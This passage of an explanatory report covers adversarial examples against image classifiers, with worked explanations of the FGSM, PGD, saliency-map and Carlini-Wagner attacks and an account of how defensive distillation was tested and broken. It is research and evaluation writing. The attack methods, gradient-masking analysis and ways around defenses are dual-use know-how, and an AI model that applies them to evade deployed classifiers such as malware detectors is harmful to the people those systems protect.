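# Adversarial-example defenses designed by attack researchers and later broken

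## What is an adversarial example, and when is a defense broken?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known case, the image classifier GoogLeNet correctly recognized a panda in a photograph. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then added a pattern too faint for people to see, and GoogLeNet labeled the result a gibbon. Szegedy and other researchers had reported such errors in neural networks the year before.

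The same trick can get a malicious program past a malware detector, so researchers soon began to look for defenses, with little success at first. In their December 2016 blog post *Breaking things is easy*, Papernot and Goodfellow wrote that the field knew many ways to attack machine learning models and very few ways to defend them. Both belong to a small group of researchers who invented well-known attacks and also proposed defenses, some of which other people later broke. Three of those defenses are well documented. Defensive distillation (2015) retrains a network on its own softened outputs. Ensemble adversarial training (2017) trains a network on adversarial examples made for other networks. Thermometer encoding (2018) replaces each pixel value with a string of bits. Researchers who know how to attack might be expected to test their own defenses hard. Judging whether they did requires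 knowing how the attacks work and when a defense counts as broken.

### What an image classifier computes

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a gray image and three for each pixel of a color image, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network passes this list $x$ through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. At the end stands one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written $Z(x)$. A last function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

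$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a network has only three classes, panda, gibbon and bus, and gives a photograph the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the answer is "panda".

The loss is a number for how wrong the network is about one image. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$:

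$$L(x, y) = -\log F(x)_y$$

For the panda this comes to about 0.42. It falls toward 0 as the probability the network assigns to the right answer rises toward 1, and it grows without limit as that probability shrinks toward 0.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient, meaning how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes, and training moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, which has one number per pixel. Brightening a pixel raises the loss if its number is positive, and darkening it raises the loss if the number is negative. One run of backpropagation computes the numbers for every pixel.

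### Distances and budgets

An attacker who may change the image without limit can replace the panda with a gibbon, so an attack is meaningful only if the change must stay small. Researchers mostly measure the size of a change in one of three ways. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes all three. The $L_0$ distance counts the pixels that differ. The $L_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel.

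Suppose a gray image has four pixels, with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. Raising the second pixel from 0.50 to 1.00 gives an $L_0$ distance of 1, and $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances of 0.50. Moving all four pixels by 0.03 gives an $L_0$ distance of 4, an $L_2$ distance of 0.06 and an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.03. A person would notice the white pixel and probably miss the four small shifts, but the four shifts are the larger change by $L_0$ distance.

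The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest distance the attacker may move an image. For a distance measure $D$, a changed version $x'$ of an image $x$ is an adversarial example if $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. A typical budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, is an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.031, which lets every color value change by about 8 of its 256 levels. Budgets for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are much larger because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper and a digit stays readable under heavy gray noise.

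None of these distances matches human perception well, and a real attacker doesn't have to limit changes by any of them. They are useful because they make claims checkable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) is a guide to testing whose nine authors include Papernot, Goodfellow and the attack researcher Alexey Kurakin. They concede that a model that resists such bounded changes may not be safe in realistic settings, but they think a model that fails against bounded changes will nearly always fail in realistic settings too.

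### From one step to many

With an $L_\infty$ budget the attacker may move every pixel by up to $\epsilon$, and the question is which way to move each one. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, the answer would be exact. Write $g_i$ for the gradient at pixel $i$ and $\delta_i$ for the change to that pixel. The loss then rises by the sum of all the products $g_i \delta_i$, and each product is as large as possible when $\delta_i$ has the full size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014:

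$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

If the gradient at the four pixels above is 0.8, −0.1, 0.3 and −2.0 and the budget is 0.03, the attack adds 0.03 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 0.03 from the others. The predicted rise in the loss is 0.03 × (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 2.0), or about 0.1. The rise can be much larger for a real image, which has far more than four pixels.

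Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of why adversarial examples exist on this. In a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$, the best perturbation shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. The effect therefore grows with the size of the image, even though the budget per pixel stays the same. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If the weights averaged 0.05, a budget of 0.031 would move the score by almost 4.8. In the earlier example, the panda score was only 1.0 higher than the gibbon score. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average. The argument applies to deep networks only to the extent that they behave roughly linearly, and the experiments suggested that they are linear enough for the attack to work. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, the one-step attack made a deep network misclassify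 89.4% of the altered digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

Still, the gradient is only the slope at the starting point. A deep network's loss curves, and a full-sized step along the initial slope can overshoot or go the wrong way. The natural repair is to take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new point, and continue. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, did this under the name "basic iterative method":

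$$x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping pulls back any pixel that is more than $\epsilon$ from its original value or outside the valid range. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the budget $\epsilon$ is 0.03 and the step is 0.02. The first step takes it to 0.52. The second would take it to 0.54, but clipping returns it to 0.53. If the gradient at that pixel has changed sign by then, the third step brings it back to 0.51, a correction that a single-step attack cannot make. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one level out of 255 per step and used 20 steps for a budget of 16 levels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the iterative method fooled the classifier more often than the one-step method at every budget below 48 levels.

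Most later work uses a version called projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget, repeatedly apply the same kind of step, and project the result back onto the allowed region each time. For an $L_\infty$ budget, the projection is the clipping already described, so the main difference from Kurakin's method is the random start, which allows many attempts on one image. The team restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but they noted that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

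*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defenses. FGSM, a one-step attack, was created to show that networks behave linearly, and Carlini and colleagues point out that it was never intended as a strong test. Testing a defense only against FGSM therefore gives very little evidence that it is robust.

Both attacks also supply the raw material for a defense. Adversarial training means making adversarial examples during training, labeling them with their correct classes and having the network learn from them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with FGSM and cut the MNIST error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD in its place and treated training as a contest:

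$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part maximizes the loss over perturbations $\delta$ within the budget, and the outer part minimizes that worst-case loss over the weights $\theta$. Their CIFAR-10 network still classified 46% of test images correctly under their strongest attacks. This is its robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

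### What the attacker knows

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can compute gradients, which requires access to the network's weights. An attack by someone who knows the weights and the defense is a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the weights and can at most submit inputs and read the network's outputs.

Black-box attacks can work because adversarial examples transfer, meaning an image altered to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. An attacker can therefore train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its weights, and send the resulting images to the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel, Goodfellow, Jha and two co-authors tried this on models hosted by Amazon and Google, which misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the adversarial examples,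 respectively.

Security engineers have long assumed that an opponent will learn how a system works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues apply it to defenses against adversarial examples. The designer may keep something like a password secret, or draw fresh random numbers for each input, but has to assume that the attacker knows the method. Running existing attacks with their standard settings is therefore a poor test, since their inventors tuned them on other models. A sound evaluation needs an adaptive attack, one designed or modified for the particular defense.

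The difference matters most when a defense interferes with gradients. For example, a defense might round every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient with respect to the original pixels is zero almost everywhere. FGSM then has no direction to move in, and PGD stays where it started. But the adversarial examples still exist and may even be easier to reach. Changing a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the network's input from 0.5 to 0.6, which is five times as much. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient, or can craft the examples on a substitute network that does no rounding.

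This is gradient masking, in which a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker but adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from how a defense is constructed, as in the rounding example. Masking can also arise when a network learns misleading gradients during training. Both kinds tend to show up in attack results. An iterative white-box attack should do better than a single-step or black-box attack, so if it does worse than either, its search has probably got stuck.

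### Why a failed attack proves little

Suppose an attack on a defended model finds adversarial examples for 400 of 1,000 test images. The attack may have missed adversarial examples for the other 600, so robust accuracy against every possible attack within the budget is *at most* 60%. If a better attack succeeds on 950 of the images, this upper bound drops to 5%, and no later attack can raise it. The first measurement was correct, but it would have been a mistake to treat the 60% as a property of the model alone, because it also depended on the attack.

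Attacks give an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within the budget. Such proofs existed by 2019, but Carlini and colleagues describe them as often intractable even for networks of modest size, and they usually cover only the specific images checked. The evidence for most defenses is therefore that the attacks tried so far have failed. Athalye and colleagues call this an asymmetry, because a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

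Ordinary testing can easily miss rare failures. A few hundred random test images give a decent estimate of average accuracy, but a system that fails once in a billion cases will pass a million random trials more than 99.9% of the time. Only a deliberate search has much chance of finding the failure, and its success depends on the skill of the person directing it. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers who have just built a defense to try as hard as they can to defeat it.

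A failed attack is some evidence that a defense is robust if there is reason to think the attack would have succeeded against a weak defense. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing this by modifying the defense so that adversarial examples certainly exist, then running the same attack on the modified version. If the attack finds none, its failure against the original defense is not evidence of robustness.

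### Refuted claims, stated limits and erosion

A defense's threat model is the set of conditions under which its designers claim it will hold (the distance measure, the budget, and what the attacker knows and wants). This report calls a defense broken only if someone has shown that it fails under those conditions, since someone can always defeat it under others. Carlini and colleagues also use this narrow sense. For example, if the designers claim robustness to $L_2$ changes of at most 1.5, finding adversarial examples under some $L_\infty$ budget is useful research, but Carlini and colleagues do not count it as a break.

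A defense fails seriously when an attack refutes its robustness claim within the threat model it specified. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partially. Because the attacks stayed within each defense's own threat model, the team could conclude that the original tests had been inadequate.

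A defense is not broken when an attack exposes a limit that its paper already stated. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) call white-box security the stronger notion and the one they would ideally want, but they aim for black-box security as "a reasonable and more tractable goal". A successful white-box attack on their models shows the limit of the protection without contradicting the paper, which is why Athalye and colleagues left this defense out of their study.

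A defense's reported robustness can also erode, meaning that a stronger attack lowers the figure without refuting the claim. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Like any such figure, this was an upper bound, and a stronger attack could lower it to, say, 43%. The figure would then be out of date, but the network would still resist far more attacks than an ordinary one. Athalye and colleagues attacked this defense too and wrote that their results "do not invalidate the claims in the paper". A large enough drop would count as refutation, but there is no agreed threshold. A drop to 43% is clearly erosion and a drop to 5% is clearly refutation, but some real cases lie in between.

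The wording of a paper's claim also matters. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%. That measurement remains true even if a later attack refutes the conclusion they drew from it, that distilled networks are less sensitive to adversarial examples and so "more suitable for deployment in security sensitive settings".

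### Who had attacked before defending

In this report, an attack author is a researcher who had published a recognized attack before proposing a given defense. The label covers researchers with quite different kinds of experience.

| Researcher | Earlier attack | Adversarial-example attack? | Later defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel, Somesh Jha, Ananthram Swami | Saliency-map attack, November 2015 | Yes | Defensive distillation, November 2015; for Papernot and McDaniel also ensemble adversarial training, 2017 |
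| Ian Goodfellow | Fast gradient sign method, December 2014 | Yes | Ensemble adversarial training, 2017; thermometer encoding, 2018 |
| Alexey Kurakin | Basic iterative method, July 2016 | Yes | Ensemble adversarial training, 2017 |
| Florian Tramèr | Model extraction, September 2016 | No | Ensemble adversarial training, 2017 |

The saliency-map attack works under the $L_0$ distance, changing only a few pixels chosen for their effect on the output. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used it to make a classifier label an MNIST digit as any other digit they chose, with 97.10% success, while altering about 4% of the input values on average.

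Tramèr's attack comes from a neighboring field, model stealing. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) shows how a customer of an online prediction service can reconstruct the model behind it from its answers to queries. This procedure doesn't make a model misclassify an input. An attacker could use the stolen copy as a substitute for the original when crafting adversarial examples, and the paper lists easier evasion among the dangers, but Tramèr's entry in the table counts as attack experience only if the term includes model stealing.

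Defensive distillation also calls for some caution, because it and the saliency-map attack both appeared in November 2015. The defense paper cites the attack as earlier work, so its authors qualify as attack researchers, but the attack had almost no public history when they used it to test their defense.

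## What did defensive distillation do, and how did its authors test it?

Defensive distillation changes how a network learns, but not its layers or how fast it classifies images. Papernot and colleagues presented it in May 2016 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, six months after posting the paper online. They wanted a defense that required little change to a network's architecture and had little effect on its accuracy or speed. It also had to work on inputs close to legitimate ones, since people can easily spot an image that looks nothing like real data.

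### Training the same network twice

The method adapts an older technique for shrinking networks. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues had trained small networks to imitate large ones, using the large network's probabilities instead of class labels. Papernot's team kept the two rounds of training but made both networks the same size, because they wanted to resist attacks, not compress the network.

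Both rounds use a softmax with an extra parameter, the temperature $T$, which divides every logit:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{Z(x)_l/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. The panda photograph in the earlier example had logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, which gave probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. At $T = 20$ the same logits give 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. As $T$ grows, the probabilities get closer together, but their order never changes.

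The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network on the images and their correct labels, with the softmax at a high temperature such as 20 or 100.
2. Run every training image through this network, still at temperature $T$, and record the probabilities. These "soft labels" replace the original labels.
3. Train a second network, with the same architecture, on the soft labels at the same temperature.
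4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

Soft labels include information that ordinary labels leave out. If someone writes a 7 so badly that it looks like a 1, the ordinary label is still "7". The first network might assign a probability of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1, and the second network learns from those probabilities that the two digits resemble each other.

### Why it was supposed to work

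Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons in their conference slides. One concerns the soft labels. With ordinary labels, the loss contains only the probability of the correct class. With soft labels, it contains a term for every class:

$$L = -\sum_i F(x)_i \log F^d(x)_i$$

Here $F$ is the first network and $F^d$ is the second, distilled one. The team argued that this constrains the whole output during training, so that the network fits individual images less tightly and gives more consistent outputs for inputs close to them.

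Their own analysis somewhat undercuts this. The loss is lowest when the second network exactly reproduces the first network's probabilities, so perfect training would just copy the first network. The team conceded this but replied that real training is imperfect and that the second network did behave better in experiments. They also acknowledged that they had not proved that distilled networks generalize better than ordinary ones.

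The other reason is the temperature itself. Differentiating the softmax shows how fast the probability of class $i$ responds to input value $j$:

$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{F_i}{T}\left(r_i - \sum_l F_l\, r_l\right)$$

Here $r_l$ is the rate at which the logit of class $l$ responds to the same input value. The $T$ in the denominator weakens the response as the temperature rises. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the panda logit at a rate of 1 without changing the other two logits. The panda probability then rises at a rate of about 0.22 at $T = 1$ and 0.011 at $T = 20$, about a twentieth as fast. From this the team derived a proposition that the distance an attacker must move an image to shift the probabilities by a fixed amount never shrinks as $T$ rises, and goes to infinity as $T$ does.

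The proposition is about probabilities, but an attacker wants to change the class. The class depends only on which logit is largest, and dividing every logit by the same temperature doesn't change that. "Gibbon" overtakes "panda" when the gap of 1.0 between their logits closes, whether $T = 1$ or $T = 20$. A network with fixed weights therefore has the same adversarial examples at every temperature. The derivation also holds the logits fixed, but a network trained at a different temperature will learn different weights and therefore different logits.

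Step 4 weakens the argument because setting $T = 1$ removes the helpful factor of $1/T$. The team assumed that the smoothness would remain. Resetting the temperature doesn't change the weights, and their intuition was that training had built the low sensitivity into them. They had no proof of this, so the case for the defense depended heavily on the experiments.

### The attack they used

For those experiments, the team used their own saliency-map attack, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. It requires the derivative of every class score with respect to every pixel, or 7,840 derivatives for an MNIST image with 784 pixels and ten possible classes. The fast gradient sign method requires only the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, or 784 derivatives.

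The attacker first picks a target class $t$, for example 3 for an image of a 7. A pixel is useful if brightening it raises the score of the target and lowers the combined score of all the other classes. Very few single pixels do both, so Papernot and colleagues searched over pairs. For each pair of pixels $(p, q)$ the attack computes

$$\alpha = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}$$

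It considers only pairs with positive $\alpha$ and negative $\beta$, and picks the one with the largest $-\alpha\beta$.

The attack paper gives an example of why pairs help. Brightening one pixel raises the target at a rate of 5, but the pixel doesn't qualify on its own because brightening it also raises the other classes by a total of 0.1. Brightening another pixel lowers the other classes by 6 but also lowers the target by 0.5. Together, the two pixels have an $\alpha$ of 4.5 and a $\beta$ of −5.9, which satisfies both conditions and gives a score of about 26.6.

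The attack sets both chosen pixels to full brightness, removes them from the search, recomputes all the derivatives and looks for the next pair. It stops when the network outputs the target class or when the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. The search is greedy and never undoes a change, so a poor early choice stays in the final image.

The team let the attack change at most 112 pixels, or 14.29% of an MNIST image. They based the limit on a survey in which workers on an online platform identified altered digits. The workers named about 90% of the digits correctly when the changes were below this limit and 71% when they were above it.

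Papernot and colleagues changed one detail of the attack between the two papers. In the attack paper, they took the derivatives of the logits, because the softmax led to "extreme derivative values" that made the saliency map less accurate. When they attacked distilled networks, they took the derivatives of the softmax probabilities instead, which Carlini and Wagner learned by asking them. The choice is odd, since the defense works by altering the softmax. It probably didn't decide the outcome, because the logit version of the attack also fails on distilled networks.

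### What the experiments found

The team trained nine-layer networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which classified 99.51% and 80.95% of the test images correctly without distillation. For each network, they drew 100 test images at random and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong classes, making 900 attempts per network. An attempt failed if it did not reach its target class within 112 changes to the image's input values. They kept this limit for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 input values, so the attacker could change less than 4% of them.

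| Training | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| $T = 1$ | 91.00% | 92.78% |
| $T = 2$ | 82.23% | 87.67% |
| $T = 5$ | 24.67% | 67.00% |
| $T = 10$ | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| $T = 20$ | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| $T = 40$ | 0.45% | 9.34% |
| $T = 100$ | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At $T = 100$, only about 4 of the 900 attempts on MNIST and 46 of those on CIFAR-10 succeeded. This looked like a breakthrough compared with adversarial training, which Papernot and colleagues had tried in the attack paper. Adding 18,000 adversarial examples to the MNIST training set had cut their attack's success rate by only 7.2%.

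At $T = 1$, the second network learns from the first one's probabilities without any softening by temperature. The attack did almost as well as before on MNIST and slightly better on CIFAR-10. Repeating the training with soft labels therefore gave almost no protection, and nearly all of the effect came from the temperature. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because probabilities at $T = 1$ are closer to ordinary labels and contain less extra information than at higher temperatures, but it counts against the first of the two reasons the team had given.

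The gains level off at high temperatures, which the team plausibly attributed to the soft labels hardly changing as the temperature rises further. In their measurements, the largest probability that the CIFAR-10 network gave to any class, averaged over images, was 0.72 at $T = 1$, 0.14 at $T = 20$ and 0.11 at $T = 40$. With ten classes, it can't go below 0.10.

The defense had little effect on accuracy. At temperature $T = 20$, the distilled MNIST network classified 99.05% of test images correctly, and the distilled CIFAR-10 network 81.39%, slightly more than the undistilled CIFAR-10 network. Across all temperatures, accuracy changed by at most about 1.4 points on either dataset.

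The team then measured the gradients on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Distillation at $T = 100$ cut the number of images with an average gradient above 0.001 from 4,763 to 172, and raised the number with an average gradient below $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908. The team described this as a reduction by factors of more than $10^{30}$ and took it as evidence that distillation had made the network smoother.

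The derivative argument accounts for a reduction by a factor of only about $T$, which is 100 here, and even that factor should disappear when the temperature returns to 1. A reduction by a factor of $10^{30}$ suggests that something else was happening to the gradients.

The paper's confidence figures are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the distilled network's output varied gently. For each CIFAR-10 test image, the team recorded the probability of the predicted class if the prediction was right and zero if it was wrong, then averaged these values. The average rose from 71.85% at $T = 1$ to 81.06% at $T = 20$, which the team correctly reported as an increase in confidence. Because wrong answers count as zero, the average can never exceed the network's accuracy, which was 81.39% at $T = 20$. So when the distilled network was right, it gave the correct class an average probability above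 99%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, later traced the attack's failure to greatly enlarged logits.

### Measuring robustness with one's own attack

The paper also claims that distillation makes networks more robust in a precise sense. It defines robustness as the average size of the smallest change that alters the network's answer:

$$\rho(F) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \;\text{ such that } F \text{ classifies } x+\delta \text{ differently from } x\right]$$

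This definition is close to what a user of the network would want to know, but nobody can compute the minimum for a deep network, because that would mean searching through every possible change. The team estimated it with the saliency-map attack. For each of the 10,000 test images, they ran the attack toward all nine wrong classes and kept the smallest number of changed input values. By this estimate, robustness on MNIST rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79% at $T = 20$, an increase of 790%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at $T = 50$, an increase of 556%.

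Like robust accuracy, this estimate depends on the attack. A weak attack overstates the smallest change needed, and the saliency-map attack changed more pixels than necessary even on undefended networks. Carlini and Wagner compared it with a later attack of their own on undefended MNIST networks. For a randomly chosen target class, the saliency-map attack changed 45 to 56 pixels on average, depending on the version, while theirs changed 16. For the easiest of the nine target classes, the saliency-map attack changed 17 to 20 pixels and theirs changed 8.5. Papernot's team could not have known these results in 2015, but they did know that their search was a greedy heuristic with no guarantee of finding the minimum.

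The estimate was almost certainly not equally loose for both networks, which makes it unreliable for comparing them. The highest robustness figure in the paper, 14.08% of an MNIST image, is about 110 pixels, and the attack could change at most 112. If failed attempts were counted as 112 pixels, as they were in one of the attack paper's averages, an attack that nearly always failed would give an average close to 112 however close the nearest adversarial example was. With a limit of 200 pixels, the same network might have looked almost twice as robust. On MNIST, the fall in attack success and the rise in robustness are largely the same finding, that this particular attack stopped working, although the paper presents them as separate.

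### The attacks they left out

The team tested distillation against only this attack and left other ways of crafting adversarial examples and measuring distance to future work. Two older attacks were already public. One was the optimization method that Szegedy and others used in 2013, and the other was the fast gradient sign method, which takes very little compute.

In the summer of 2016, Papernot and McDaniel tested their defense further in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. They ran the fast gradient sign method on all 10,000 MNIST test images with a perturbation budget of 0.3. The attack succeeded 88.03% of the time against an ordinary network and less than 1.5% of the time against one distilled at $T = 100$.

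This was weaker support than it looks. Both attacks compute derivatives of the distilled network's output, and the original paper had already reported that distillation shrinks these almost to zero. This gradient masking would be enough to stop both attacks. A transfer attack would have been a more informative test, since the attacker computes all the gradients on another network. The team had discussed transfer in the attack paper.

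In the paper's discussion section, Papernot and colleagues did not consider how an attacker might adapt to distillation, though they had just described an attacker adapting to another defense. Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio had placed a denoising autoencoder, a network that cleans up corrupted inputs, in front of a classifier, and it removed much of the adversarial noise. Papernot and colleagues pointed out that this defense fails once the attacker crafts adversarial examples for the two networks combined. They reported no comparable attempt on distillation. Their two papers on distillation used only attacks that they or others had designed for ordinary networks.

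## How was defensive distillation broken, and how did its authors respond?

In July 2016, two months after Papernot's team presented defensive distillation, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, posted a short paper showing that a slightly modified saliency-map attack could make a distilled network classify almost every image as the attacker's chosen class. In August they posted a longer paper with a much stronger attack. Both papers attribute the earlier attacks' failure to the size of the logits.

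### Why the gradients vanished

During training, the distilled network's softmax divides every logit by $T$, so logits $T$ times larger give the same probabilities and loss as the original logits would without the division. Training still pushes the probability of the correct class toward 1, and Carlini and Wagner pointed out that the network achieves this by learning larger logits. On MNIST, they measured the $L_1$ norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values). It averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at $T = 100$, about 83 times as much. On the distilled network, its standard deviation across images was 457.

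Resetting the temperature to 1 stops the division but leaves the large logits in place. Suppose an ordinary network with only two classes gives a photograph a panda logit of 5 and a gibbon logit of 0. The gibbon probability is then about 0.0067. Now suppose the distilled network is an exact copy except that every logit is 100 times larger. The gap between the classes is 500, and at $T = 1$ the gibbon probability is

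$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{500}} \approx 7 \times 10^{-218}$$

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. The computer therefore rounds the gibbon probability to exactly 0 and the panda probability to exactly 1.

The gradient disappears along with the gibbon probability. With two classes, the loss rises at a rate equal to the gibbon probability times the rate at which the gap closes. If brightening a pixel closes the ordinary network's gap at a rate of 2, the loss rises at a rate of 0.0067 × 2, or about 0.013. In the enlarged copy, the gap closes at a rate of 200, but the gibbon probability is 0, so the gradient is also 0 and the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax brings the gap back to 5 and the gradient back to 0.013.

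Both networks have the same adversarial examples. The gap in the copy starts 100 times as large but closes 100 times as fast, so the copy's answer changes at the same images.

A real distilled network isn't an exact copy, but the example explains the measurements that Papernot's team had interpreted as smoothness. The gradient shrinks exponentially as the gap grows, and a gap of about 92 shrinks it by a factor of $10^{40}$. Enlarged logits can therefore account for the tiny gradients that the team found on most CIFAR-10 images. The team had measured the gradients at ordinary images, where the distilled network's probabilities are flat, but the probabilities change abruptly near the boundary between two classes.

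This explains why the saliency-map attack failed on distilled networks when Papernot's team ran it using the softmax probabilities. It doesn't explain why the version that uses the logits, and so bypasses the softmax, also fails. Carlini and Wagner blamed that failure on how the attack weighs the classes. The attack only brightens pixels that lower the combined logits of all the classes other than the target, and it counts each of those classes equally. Raising a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 leaves its probability near zero, whereas lowering the leading class's logit from 10 to 0 can change the prediction. A pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15 would help the attacker, but the attack excludes it. Carlini and Wagner argued that distillation magnifies this flaw by enlarging the logits.

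Carlini and Wagner's explanation is incomplete. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies the attack's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by 100, which changes neither their signs nor the ranking of the pixel pairs. If distillation only scaled the logits, the attack would pick the same pixels as on the ordinary network and succeed equally often. Distillation must also have changed how the logits respond to individual pixels relative to one another, which they did not measure.

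### The July 2016 break

The repair was small. Carlini and Wagner took the derivatives of the softmax probabilities, as Papernot's team had, but first divided the logits by $T$. They also chose one pixel at a time instead of a pair, which made the search several hundred times cheaper, and they replaced the product $-\alpha\beta$ with a difference. Writing $\hat{F}$ for the softmax of $Z/T$, the attack picks the pixel $p$ with the largest value of

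$$2\,\frac{\partial \hat{F}_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat{F}_j}{\partial x_p}$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their rates of change add up to 0 and the sum drops out. The rule amounts to picking the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

On MNIST networks distilled at $T = 100$, this attack reached its target class for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. Papernot's team had reported a success rate of 0.45% at the same temperature, even when up to 112 pixels could be changed. Carlini and Wagner used the same nine-layer architecture, and their distilled network classified 99.1% of ordinary test images correctly, so the attack's success was not due to poor training. The attack also worked at the other temperatures between 1 and 100. It broke the defense in the narrow sense, since it used the same dataset and distance measure as the original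 tests.

The modified attack did worse against an ordinary network than against a distilled one, succeeding 86% of the time and changing 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner warned that the comparison was not entirely fair, because they had modified the attack to work better on distilled networks. Their caution seems right. The unmodified attack had succeeded 95.89% of the time on an ordinary network in tests by Papernot's team, so the changes may well have weakened it there. The results support the conclusion that distillation added no security against this attack, but they don't show that it made the network easier to attack.

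### A stronger attack

The modified attack was still a greedy search, so it couldn't reveal how small a successful change might be. The August paper treated that as an optimization problem. For an image $x$ and a target class $t$, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the network answer $t$ and keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. An optimizer can't work with the requirement "the network answers $t$" directly, because the answer jumps from one class to another. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function $f$ that is zero or less when the target class has won, and added it to the squared $L_2$ distance with a weight $c$:

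$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x + \delta)$$

They compared seven choices of $f$ and built the attack on the one that did best, which uses the logits:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

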